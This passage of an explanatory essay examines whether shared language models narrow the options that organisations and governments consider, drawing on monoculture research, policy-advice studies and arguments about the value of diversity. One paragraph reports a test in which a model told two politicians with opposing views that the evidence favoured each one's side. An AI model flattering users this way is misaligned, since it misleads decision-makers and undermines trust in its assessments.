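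Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of "settled disagreement". Minority opinions carried more weight after the criticisms, which is some evidence for this reply. But the system selects statements that members are predicted to endorse, so the selected statement will describe the disagreement only if members prefer statements that do.

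Private participation also lets people state an unpopular view without facing the rest of the group, and write their first opinion before anyone else's can influence it. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people's ideas became more alike when they saw only one another's, so writing separately at first may preserve some variety. A mediator could collect opinions privately and still let members question each other afterwards.

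Other designs include disagreement in the output. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want AI to help people reflect, summarise their contributions and keep the discussion civil, without drawing conclusions for them. They point to platforms that show how opinions are distributed, so that participants can see where they agree and where they legitimately differ. They also warn that minority views are often underrepresented in models' training data and summaries, so a summary alone is not enough.

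One such platform is Pol.is, where participants vote on one another's short statements and software groups people who vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this map of disagreement with the Habermas Machine's single statement. It also describes research on choosing several statements that represent opinions in proportion to how common they are. For example, if five statements represent 100 residents, a view that 20 of them share should get one. Proportionality gives much less protection to a proposal that only one resident makes.

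*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) presents a tool meant to help people on the losing side of a decision feel heard and understand other people's experiences. In an experiment, 181 online workers took part in an AI interview about workplace policies, viewed a visualisation, did both or did neither. Given that aim, the researchers measured whether participants considered the process legitimate, not how many proposals remained at the end.

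A map of opinions can keep a minority's proposal in view even when most people reject it, but it cannot show a proposal that nobody has made. To add one, a mediator has to contribute something new, as the deliberative AI in Delft did. The study of the discussion bot described earlier comes closest to testing whether this widens a discussion, because the researchers counted distinct arguments. They found slightly more of them, but did not count courses of action.

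## What happens when many organisations consult the same models?

A town that asks a language model for ideas sees only its own list of options, so it can't tell whether fifty other towns have received the same one. If they have, they may all miss the same option or make the same mistake, even if each decides a little better than it would have without the model. Most research on this kind of monoculture concerns algorithms that rank people, especially job applicants, so not all of its results carry over to policy.

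### Two firms and one ranking

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) describe two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Some candidates are more valuable than others, and their true order is the same for both firms, but neither firm knows it. Each firm can get a ranking from its own manager, whose mistakes are unrelated to the other manager's, or from an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

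Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A manager ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires. The figures use the Mallows model, one of the paper's models of imperfect ranking, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 2 for the managers and 2.15 for the algorithm.

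| Invented example | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its manager | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both firms use it and get 6.17 each, although they would have got 6.21 each by relying on their managers. This calculation shows a social dilemma similar to the one Doshi and Hauser suspected among story writers.

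The firm that hires second does worse when both firms use the algorithm, because it gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate, worth 5.00 on average. When both use managers, its hire averages 5.27, because the managers often disagree about who is best and the firm can then still hire its own manager's first choice. The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm (7.33 against 7.14), but by less than the other loses.

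Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the managers are, under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is worth more on average than its second choice. Second, a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best candidate.

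Let $U_A$ and $U_H$ be the average value that the firm hiring first gets from the algorithm and from its manager. Let $U_{AH}$ be what the firm hiring second gets from its manager after its rival has used the algorithm, and define $U_{AA}$ and $U_{HH}$ in the same way. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a manager, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own manager. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm does better with the algorithm. Somewhere in between, the choice makes no difference:

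$$U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH}.$$

The inequality is the condition about weaker rivals. The left side is the total value of both hires when the firms share the algorithm, and the right side is the total when both use managers. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than at this point, both firms strictly prefer it, but the total is still lower than when both use managers.

The proof shows that better advice for each organisation can make all of them worse off, but not that it usually does. A much more accurate algorithm would help both firms. The losses in the paper's examples are also small: about 4% in one with three candidates, and an average of 0.551 instead of 0.552 in one with three firms. With some kinds of ranking error, sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps.

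*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss when firms in a hiring market use the same ranking of candidates, and concludes that sharing a ranking does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically if firms account for their rivals having the same ranking. For example, a firm might skip the top candidate, whom everyone else will be pursuing.

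### The same people rejected everywhere

An applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects can apply to another. But if the other firm uses the same system or a similar one, it may make the same mistake. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how often the same people fail everywhere with the ratio

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom all } k \text{ systems fail}}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_k},$$

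where $f_i$ is the share of people whom system $i$ fails. The denominator is the share whom all the systems would fail if their errors were independent. Suppose three lenders each wrongly turn down 20% of reliable borrowers. With independent errors, 0.8% of these borrowers would get no loan from any of them. If one model made all three decisions, the figure would be 20%, and $H$ would be 25.

The researchers trained sets of systems on credit and census data to predict, for instance, whether someone had a job or health insurance. In some sets, every system learned from the same people's records. In others, each system learned from different people's records in the same dataset. Sharing records usually raised $H$ but hardly affected accuracy, so testing each system separately would not have revealed the increase. $H$ was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing groups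 could miss some of the people whom every system fails.

Sharing a model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Systems built from scratch had more failures in common than systems built on CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training data made systems built on it less likely to pick up the quirks of one photo collection. Retraining all of a shared model also produced less overlap in failures than adding a thin layer on top. Organisations can therefore build on the same model without failing in the same cases.

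In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) note that someone who applies to several firms with very similar systems has close to a single try. They separate two causes of failure. The shared training data may contain nobody like the applicant, and then training another model on the same data doesn't help much. Or the failure may come from chance during training, and then another training run may succeed. The same distinction probably applies to the options a model suggests. Asking again can bring up an option the model rarely suggests, but is less likely to bring up one unlike anything in its training data or the prompt.

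### Ten bodies looking for a policy that works

Suppose ten public bodies, such as town councils, each have a 10% chance of finding a policy that substantially reduces homelessness. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Now suppose that a language model raises each body's chance to 15% but leads all ten to try the same policy. That policy either works or it doesn't, so the chance that anyone succeeds is 15%. Each body's prospects are half as good again, while the chance that the group finds anything has fallen by more than three-quarters. To get back to 65%, the bodies would need $m$ independent attempts with the model, where

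$$1 - 0.85^m = 0.65, \qquad m = \frac{\ln 0.35}{\ln 0.85} \approx 6.5.$$

The change is gradual if the bodies adopt the model one at a time.

| Bodies using the model (invented example) | Chance that at least one body succeeds | Average number of bodies that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 15% | 1.5 |

The first organisation to use the model helps the group, because it makes a better attempt that nobody else is making. Each later organisation gives up its own attempt and repeats an existing one. It still has a good reason to switch, because its own chance of success rises from 10% to 15%.

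The last column is the relevant one only if the bodies can't see a success and copy it. In that case, the model is an improvement. Suppose instead that each unsuccessful body copies a successful policy with probability $c$. If the bodies search independently, an average of $1 + 5.5c$ end up with a good policy. If they all follow the model, the average stays at 1.5, because they succeed or fail together and so have nothing to copy. Searching independently is therefore better if $c$ is above about 9%.

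Councils will find it hard to tell whether a homelessness policy has succeeded, because results can take years to show, and rents and unemployment change in the meantime. A council that can't tell a good policy from a lucky one will copy both. Councils must also agree on what counts as success. If one wants fewer people on the streets and another wants residents to have homes of their own, a compulsory shelter could be a success for the first and a failure for the second.

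The example also assumes that a policy works everywhere or nowhere. If success depends on local conditions, ten towns that try the same policy are making more than one attempt, since it could fail in nine and work in the tenth. The loss from imitation would then be smaller, but copying a policy that worked elsewhere would also help less.

Finally, the example compares two extremes, full independence without AI and complete imitation with it. In the earlier invented case of ten towns, the number of different measures adopted fell from eight to four, not from ten to one. With the same chances of success per measure, the probability that at least one works would fall only from 57% to 48%. Councils without AI aren't independent either, because they read the same reports and hire the same consultants. But ten unaided searches would have a lower chance of success than the model's single policy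 only if they were so alike that they amounted to fewer than about 1.5 independent attempts.

### Does the argument carry over from hiring?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the paper on two firms. He and Hedden mainly dispute the worry about people whom every firm rejects. If ten firms have one job each and twelve people apply, two will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Using different algorithms doesn't protect any particular person either, because someone whom every firm ranks second can still end up with nothing if each firm prefers a different candidate.

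This is a good reply for hiring, but it depends on two firms being unable to employ the same person. Once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next has to look further down the list. Towns can all adopt the same policy, so all ten can build a night shelter and ignore rent subsidies. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that such cases are different, and give the example of film awards. Every jury can choose the same actor, so juries that shared one ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize. They add that juries would want to differ, since nobody would watch the same ceremony twice. Towns have much less reason to differ, because residents don't mind if the next town has the same shelter.

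Another objection to monoculture concerns how far people can influence their own chances. If every firm uses the same algorithm, someone who learns from a rejection may have nowhere new to apply. A single algorithm also gives people one target if they want to raise their scores without becoming better candidates. Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture can be either better or worse in these respects. For instance, when firms use many algorithms, an applicant can pick one and game it.

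In policy, a group with a proposal is in a similar position to an applicant. A housing charity that fails to persuade one council can try the next, but if every council starts from the same model's list, the charity may find its proposal missing each time. Conversely, a proposal that became common in the text models learn from could reach every council at once. That might help a small charity, though a well-funded lobby could probably make its proposal common more easily.

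Hedden and Raghavan find the arguments about information more convincing. In their simulations, firms with independent rankings hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate ranking. Firms that shared the average of all the independent rankings did best. In principle, a single model that combined all the knowledge of ten councils could advise them better than they could advise themselves. But someone would have to collect that knowledge, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical. To build such a model for hiring, one would have to ask every manager for an opinion, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

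The argument that fits policy best is about experimentation. Imagine that councils choose one after another between renting hotel rooms and building shelters, and each picks whichever has worked better so far. Hotel rooms are the better policy, but the first two councils to rent them have a bad winter. If every later council sees the same record, none may ever try hotel rooms again. If the councils belong to separate groups that see only their own results, an unlucky start in one group doesn't mislead the others. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the combined results of separate groups are more likely to reveal the better of two options than the results of one group with a shared record. They call this a strong reason to favour variety wherever anyone can choose any option, as councils roughly can.

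They also give reasons why the problem may be milder in practice. If people want different things, or a few ignore the recommendation, someone will try the neglected option anyway. The proof also shows that copying can have a drawback, which it did not have in the ten-bodies example. If councils copy the first apparent success too early, they stop testing alternatives, so copying is most useful after several of them have tried different things.

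### Shared models or hard questions?

Any claim that a shared model has made decisions more alike needs a baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the choice of baseline matters. Many studies treat two models as independent if they agree as often as their accuracy alone would predict. For models that are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, this expected agreement is

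$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

But organisations can also make the same errors because some questions are harder than others. In the earlier example, each of the three lenders wrongly turns down 20% of reliable borrowers. Suppose that one in five reliable borrowers has an unusual income, and that each lender wrongly turns down 60% of this group and 10% of the rest. Even if the lenders share nothing and err independently within each group, all three turn down $0.2 \times 0.6^3 + 0.8 \times 0.1^3 = 4.4\%$ of reliable borrowers. That is 5.5 times the 0.8% expected from accuracy alone, so $H$ would suggest a serious monoculture where there is none.

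Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Their baseline was a statistical model from psychological testing, in which the probability that language model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is $\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$, where $\theta_j$ is the language model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how much ability matters for that question. Once the baseline accounted for how easy each question was, much of the apparent excess agreement between the language models disappeared, and in some cases they agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted.

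This could mean that the models are less alike than earlier studies suggested, or that they are so alike that the method can't detect the similarity. The baseline has to infer how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. Jo and colleagues found no excess agreement among OpenAI's models when they included only those, but they did find it when they added other companies' models for comparison. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

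The criticism doesn't undermine the main comparison by Bommasani and colleagues between shared and separate training records, because the same people were equally hard to classify in both conditions. It applies more strongly to claims that models agree "too much" in absolute terms. Many of the experiments on ideation compare models with people, which avoids the need for a statistical baseline but requires researchers to choose which people to use.

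The reason all ten bodies failed affects what they should do next, even though it makes no immediate difference to them. If the problem is hard for everyone, switching models or returning to unaided staff won't help much.

### Do models give every company the same advice?

The strongest evidence on advice to organisations concerns business strategy. A team led by Esade Business School in Barcelona asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between pairs of strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, and using technology to replace workers or to assist them. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that across 15,000 simulations the models usually clustered around the same strategy, although the researchers had expected the choices to vary with the firm's situation. In many cases the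 models still did so when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons first.

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina, a New York University professor and one of the researchers, says the models almost uniformly chose the same trendy strategies whatever the context. The researchers call this "trendslop" because the models favoured fashionable ideas such as assisting workers.

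These choices are closer to value-laden decisions than most tasks in ideation research, since investors and employees could easily disagree about automation. The result also suggests that an organisation may not get different advice just by describing its own situation. But the models were asked to pick one of two strategies, and ChatGPT sometimes recommended both. In the work on moral dilemmas described earlier, models' preferences changed when they had more options. A strategy may also be widely recommended because it suits most firms.

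Human advice is not especially varied either. Levina compares the models to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular, and many companies already pay for such advice. A model could reduce variety further by giving the same advice to companies that would never have hired the same consultant. However, the simulations tested only what the models recommend, and companies may ignore the recommendations.

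### Different vendors, different readings

Models may propose the same strategies and still differ in how they read a document. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the same instructions and scoring guide and had them score 91 model policies on five dimensions: national security, safety, people's rights, competition between companies and economic resilience. The researchers then repeated the test on 883 other documents about AI governance.

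Grok put more than 70% of the weight on a single dimension per bill. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several goals in a policy. One document was a Biden administration rule, since revoked, on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. All three models identified it as a national security measure. Given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still classified it mainly as an export control. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved more like Grok.

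This doesn't contradict the trendslop result, because summarising a policy is a different task from recommending one. It shows that an agency's choice of vendor can affect which parts of a proposal its staff notice. If two agencies use different models, one may notice what the other misses. But not all such variety is useful, since a summary that leaves out an audit requirement doesn't add a point of view. Carvão and colleagues warn that the differences could shrink or grow with each update, and they cannot say whether training, product design or something else causes them.

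### How governments use chatbots for policy work

In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, Marsh (2026) examined government use of AI chatbots in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom for AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of algorithms. Some officials already use ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and others use tools made for government that can summarise documents, do research and suggest ideas.

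Government AI tools have many names but run on a few companies' models. Switzerland's GovGPT uses Meta's Llama, and Britain's Redbox used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Redbox had over 6,000 users in summer 2025, but the government was winding it down by October, partly because many departments could get Microsoft's Copilot for free. A list of official tools can therefore make the sources of advice look more varied than they are.

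Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, seems to use chatbots much as participants in the ideation experiments did. He told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with them, in particular Claude. He gives it unstructured thoughts, asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the answer and repeats this four or five times. Yet when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister.

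Wildberger starts with his own thoughts, so he may get more varied ideas than someone who pastes in a bare question. But Marsh points out that if many officials ask similar questions, they may agree because chatbots gave them similar answers rather than because each judged independently. A minister who receives the same recommendation from three departments would normally take that as a sign that it is sound. If all three used the same model, their agreement may be little better evidence than a single recommendation. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh's guidelines for officials, published by AlgorithmWatch, therefore advises treating such agreement as "shared influence" and not as consensus.

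Models can also preserve disagreement between officials for the wrong reasons. In one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a model answered two emails about AI regulation, each asking what the evidence most strongly supported. One came from the office of a centre-left politician who favoured strong rules, and the other from the office of a centre-right politician who worried about the burden on companies. The model told each, with medium confidence, that the evidence favoured their side. Marsh stresses that this did not always happen. When it does, the two sides still disagree, but neither has gained a new option.

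In *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, expects models to be very useful for summarising evidence and drafting advice, but finds that they tend to give "standard" answers and rarely suggest anything radical unless the user pushes them. An official who relies on a model's draft may not notice that it has put some political principles above others, and may then recommend something that conflicts with the minister's values.

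The Institute for Government thinks officials should contribute what models can't know, such as how hospital managers get around existing targets. This knowledge differs from place to place, so it could also make policies more varied. Singapore's government has given officials Ideathon, a tool for generating ideas that combines several models and lets users adjust how creative the answers are. However, combining models may not restore much variety.

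### Have actual policies become more alike?

None of these works measures whether the policies governments adopt have become more similar since officials began using chatbots. The trendslop researchers and Carvão and colleagues tested models, while AlgorithmWatch and the Institute for Government describe tools and risks. The closest evidence is the study of Change.org, which found that petitions became more alike after the site introduced an AI tool, though petitions are requests rather than policies.

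Marsh gives one possible case of a chatbot's answer becoming policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that seemed to follow a simple formula, and observers noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. Their answers also included warnings that the formula was crude and risky. Marsh calls the connection unprovable, and officials could have thought of such a simple formula themselves. Even if the connection is real, the case involves only one government, so it shows at most how a standard answer could spread if others asked the same question.

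A test would need to separate the effect of AI from the usual reasons policies converge. Governments copy each other, follow the same court rulings and apply for the same grants. Researchers could compare departments or towns that got a tool early with similar ones that got it later, as the Change.org study did with countries. They would have to compare the measures and not just the documents, because a shared tool can make two different housing plans sound alike.

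They would also need to know what officials asked, and governments have released very little of that information. Through a request, *New Scientist* obtained seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, including one about which podcasts he should appear on. According to Marsh, the British government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

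## When is a narrower range of options a loss?

If ten towns' homelessness policies became more alike after their councils began using chatbots, people might be no worse off, because the towns might all have dropped the same bad idea. The well-known arguments for the value of variety concern different kinds of variety, and one of the most popular hardly applies when people disagree about values.

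### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people are too fallible to work out in advance which ways of life are good. He thought some people had to live differently so that others could see how it turned out, and the "worth of different modes of life" could be "proved practically". Mill also thought that people differ too much for one way of life to suit everyone. He worried that England was becoming uniform, partly because people of different classes and trades now "read the same things, listen to the same things".

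Mill's argument about learning applies to the measures towns adopt rather than the options they consider. If ten councils each weigh 20 options and then all build a night shelter, they learn only about night shelters. In the invented example of the ten towns, the most relevant figure for this argument is therefore the effective number of adopted measures, which fell from 7.2 to 3.0.

The argument is weaker for councils than for individuals, because Mill defended the freedom to experiment only where it doesn't injure other people. Someone who joins a commune is experimenting on themselves, but a council that tries a compulsory shelter involves people who never volunteered.

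### Do varied groups solve problems better?

A more recent argument is that a varied group can find better solutions than a group of more able people who think alike. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, tested this with a simulation. They arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. The solver 1, 4, 11 looks one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same for four steps and 11 steps, and repeats the cycle until none of the three leads to a higher value. There are 1,320 such solvers. In a group, they take turns. When one gets stuck, the next starts from there, until none of them can improve on the solution.

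A group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.5, while a group of the ten that did best alone reached 92.6. The best solvers tended to use the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places. Even if each idea from a language model is better than what a person would suggest, the ideas could have a similar weakness if they all fail for the same reason.

Hong and Page also proved that a large enough group of solvers drawn at random from a sufficiently large pool outperforms an equally large group of the pool's best solvers. They assume that no solver always finds the best solution, that for each worse solution there is at least one solver who can improve on it, and that one solver is better than all the rest.

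The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws pick a random group, which has a 99.9% chance of including all six solvers. Another 10,000 throws create a pool, and its best fifty members are almost certainly all copies of the best solver. Copies get stuck in the same places, so fifty are no better than one. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers working together, who by assumption always succeed, with one solver who by assumption sometimes fails. Hong and Page acknowledge that the identical copies are an artefact of the simple version of their theorem, and say that in a more general version the best solvers are only similar.

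In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) extends Thompson's criticism and proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, that ability beats diversity. But that result also depends heavily on its assumptions that the able group can always make progress and that the diverse group includes a member who sometimes makes a solution worse.

The simulation doesn't depend on identical copies, and Thompson reproduced its result. She attributes it to randomness, because groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than a typical random group. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reply in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* that the benefit comes from having many different numbers to try. In their tests, groups whose members shared as few numbers as possible beat random groups throughout.

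The disagreement may come from how Hong and Page measure diversity. They compare solvers' lists of steps position by position, so 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 count as completely different, although both solvers can take the same three steps. With numbers up to 20, ten lists can get the highest diversity score while using only ten different numbers in total, whereas ten random lists use about 16 on average.

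Grim and colleagues also found a limit to the advantage of random groups. When the values are purely random, a solver's score on one circle barely predicts its score on another (a correlation of 0.16), so the "best" solvers are mostly lucky. When neighbouring solutions have similar values, the correlation rises to as much as 0.98, and high scores look more like real expertise. Groups of the best solvers then do slightly better than random groups, although random groups regain the lead if solvers can choose from a wider range of numbers. When all members search at once and then continue from the best result, groups that mix the best solvers with random ones do better than groups of only one kind.

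Geller and Misiurewicz (2023), in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, avoid copies altogether with a simpler model. There are 20 possible skills, and each problem yields only to some of them. Suppose both members of one team have the same two skills, each of which works 70% of the time when the problem allows it. The members of another team have four different skills between them, each of which works 50% of the time. If only one randomly chosen skill can solve the problem, the chances of success are

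$$\frac{2 \times (1 - 0.3^2)}{20} = 9.1\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4 \times 0.5}{20} = 10\%.$$

The varied team is slightly better in that case. If every skill can solve the problem, the more able team has a $1 - 0.3^4 = 99.2\%$ chance of solving it, compared with $1 - 0.5^4 = 93.8\%$ for the varied team. In this example, variety matters more than ability for hard problems but less for easy ones.

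The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson concludes from Hong and Page's work that it isn't true by definition that the best individuals make the best team. That seems right, but a council can't use it to decide how varied its advisers should be. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates and analyses the original models, concludes that they provide no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

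### Settling too early

Variety can also help a group by keeping an option in use until there is enough evidence to judge it. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about councils that stop renting hotel rooms after two bad winters is one example. In an influential simulation of scientists choosing between methods, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) found that communities were sometimes more reliable when their members knew less about each other's results, but took longer to reach the right answer.

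In an invented example of how this can happen, four towns each try a new policy for three winters. The new policy works in 60% of winters and the old one in 50%, but nobody knows these rates. A town drops the new policy if it worked in fewer than half of the winters the town knows about.

| | Each town sees only its own results | The towns share all 12 results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular town drops the better policy | 35% | 16% |
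| Chance that all four drop it | 1.5% | 16% |

Sharing results more than halves the risk for each town, but it also makes the chance that no town continues with the better policy about ten times as high. If that happens, no new evidence can correct the mistake.

The separation should end eventually, since towns that never compare results can't learn from each other. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2010) argues that variety should last long enough to stop people discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that it prevents them from agreeing. Limiting what people know about others' results can achieve this, as can starting with people who hold strong opposing beliefs. Doing both makes the disagreement last too long and leads to worse outcomes than doing either alone.

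*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that separation helps mainly when learning is difficult, for instance because the options are almost equally good or there is little data. In the example, if the new policy worked in 90% of winters, the chance that all four towns would drop it would be negligible with or without sharing. Homelessness policy is probably a difficult case, because it is hard to tell whether anything has worked.

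### When people disagree about success

The idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers is an example of an option that doctors neglected and later recovered. Most dismissed it after a 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. The delay harmed patients, but everyone agreed on what counted as success. Once antibiotics cured patients whose ulcers had kept coming back, it was hard to deny that the old view had missed something.

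Value-laden decisions often lack such a shared standard. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing about what makes a life good, because the evidence is complex, they give different weight to the same considerations, and their experiences shape their judgments. He called this reasonable pluralism and saw it as a lasting result of free institutions, not an error that better arguments would eventually remove.

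Romaniega points out that this conflicts with an assumption of Hong and Page's theorem. Their problem solvers search differently but agree on the value of each solution, so each change in the relay is an improvement and the relay eventually stops. Suppose instead that one councillor prefers shelters and another prefers flats, so the group has no single best solution to find. The second councillor replaces a shelter with flats, the first changes it back, and the relay never ends.

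Variety still matters in such a case, but now because people with different values need different options. Rawls thought that under reasonable pluralism, people with different ideas of a good life could still accept the same basic rights and fair procedures. But Gerald Gaus, a later philosopher whom Romaniega quotes, saw no reason to expect them to agree on one proposal.

A missing option can also hide disagreement. Suppose three of five councillors prefer shelters and two prefer flats. If flats are on the list, they lose by three votes to two, the minutes record the split, and the two councillors can try again after an election. But if a chatbot's list contains eight kinds of shelter and no flats, the same two councillors may vote for the shelter with the most privacy, and the result could be a five-nil vote that looks like a consensus. The council might then judge the policy by how many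 beds it fills, in which case a full shelter would count as a success and the council couldn't tell from its figures that it had missed anything.

Flats would probably still be considered, because they are familiar, and a housing charity, a newspaper or an opposition party would suggest them. Unfamiliar options are more likely to be overlooked, especially when the people who would want them have no organisation to speak for them.

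### The case for convergence

Some options are not worth keeping. Several of the options that the ten towns missed when they used the model may have been too expensive for any town. Even when an option is merely worse than another, the delay harms people while a group keeps trying it. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that whatever keeps a scientific community varied can also do harm by preventing it from agreeing quickly on a successful theory.

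Similar policies can also be fairer. If one town offers people who sleep outdoors a room and the next town fines them, two people in the same situation are treated very differently because of which town they are in. Similar policies also help towns coordinate, since neighbouring towns can share a waiting list for rooms only if they agree on who qualifies.

Long lists are also a burden. Comparing every pair among $n$ options takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 3 for three options, 28 for eight and 190 for 20. At two minutes each, 28 comparisons would take almost an hour and 190 would take more than six hours. Most councils would instead shorten the list first, perhaps by asking a chatbot, and could lose an unusual option at that point.

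These are good arguments, but most of them support agreement at the end of a decision, not a shared list of options at the start. Two towns can treat similar people alike by adopting the same rule after considering different alternatives. Rejecting a bad option also differs from never seeing it, because rejecting it requires someone to check that it is bad. The burden of choosing is a reason to keep lists short, but ten councils can each consider a different short list.

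### A three-part test

These arguments suggest three questions about a lost option. The first is whether the town could have carried it out, because otherwise nobody could have lived with it or learned from it. The second is whether some affected group would have preferred it to everything that remained on the list. If not, its absence leaves no one without an acceptable choice. The third is whether someone could still find it later, in which case the loss may be only a delay.

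The questions work together, so a simple formula can combine them. For an affected group $g$, let $u_g$ be how much the group values an option, $f$ the chance that the lost option $o$ is feasible, and $r$ the chance that someone finds it in time. If $S$ is the remaining list, the expected loss to the group is

$$L_g = f\,(1-r)\,\max\left(0,\; u_g(o) - \max_{s \in S} u_g(s)\right).$$

Suppose a retired bus driver knows that the local caravan park closes every winter and that its owner would rent the caravans to the council. Some people in the homeless camp have dogs, which the shelter doesn't admit. These dog owners would give the caravans 7 out of 10 and the best option on the chatbot's list 3. The heating may not be good enough, so the proposal has an 80% chance of being feasible. A model is unlikely to have information about the owner's offer, and people in other towns have no reason to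 suggest it, so the chance of finding the option later is perhaps 10%. The expected loss to the dog owners is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 4 \approx 2.9$ points, which is large on a ten-point scale.

The loss depends on circumstances as well as on the proposal. If the list also contained a rent subsidy that the dog owners rated 6, they would lose only 0.7 points. If the driver planned to speak at the next council meeting, so that $r$ was 90%, the owners would lose 0.3 points. Like the one-off arguments in Kim and colleagues' study of public debates, a proposal such as the driver's is likely to be left out of a shared list.

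Suppose someone proposes turning off the only public water tap near the camp in July to make its residents leave. This is cheap, the council could do it tomorrow, and a few neighbours might prefer it to every other option. If "feasible" meant only "possible in practice", the formula could count its absence as a loss to them. Following Mill's limit on experiments, an option should count as feasible only if the town can carry it out without seriously injuring people who haven't agreed to it. Then $f$ is zero for this proposal, and the test should not count its absence as a loss.

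Other cases are less clear. Some people consider fines for sleeping outdoors a serious injury, while others consider them ordinary law enforcement. If a chatbot leaves out fines without saying so, its list favors one side of that dispute. It would be better for the council to see the option and openly reject it if it wants to.

The test has other weaknesses. As Mill argued, people may not know whether they would prefer an option until they have seen it tried, so asking them in advance can undervalue unfamiliar options. Adding up different groups' losses also makes little sense, because their scores may not mean the same thing and the groups disagree about what is worth having. The probabilities are guesses too. The formula is more useful for identifying what a council should find out than for producing a number.

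### Which differences are worth protecting?

The test starts from a known option, but a council that wants to check a whole list needs to know which kinds of variety to look for. Rios-Sialer, who argues that diversity has meaning only in a context, proposed a method for this in January 2026. The people affected choose the features that matter to them, and each text gets a score from 0 to 1 for every feature. The average scores describe what a model typically produces. If $\alpha_i(y)$ is the score of text $y$ on feature $i$, $\bar\alpha_i$ is the average score and there are $n$ features, the text's distance from the typical answer is

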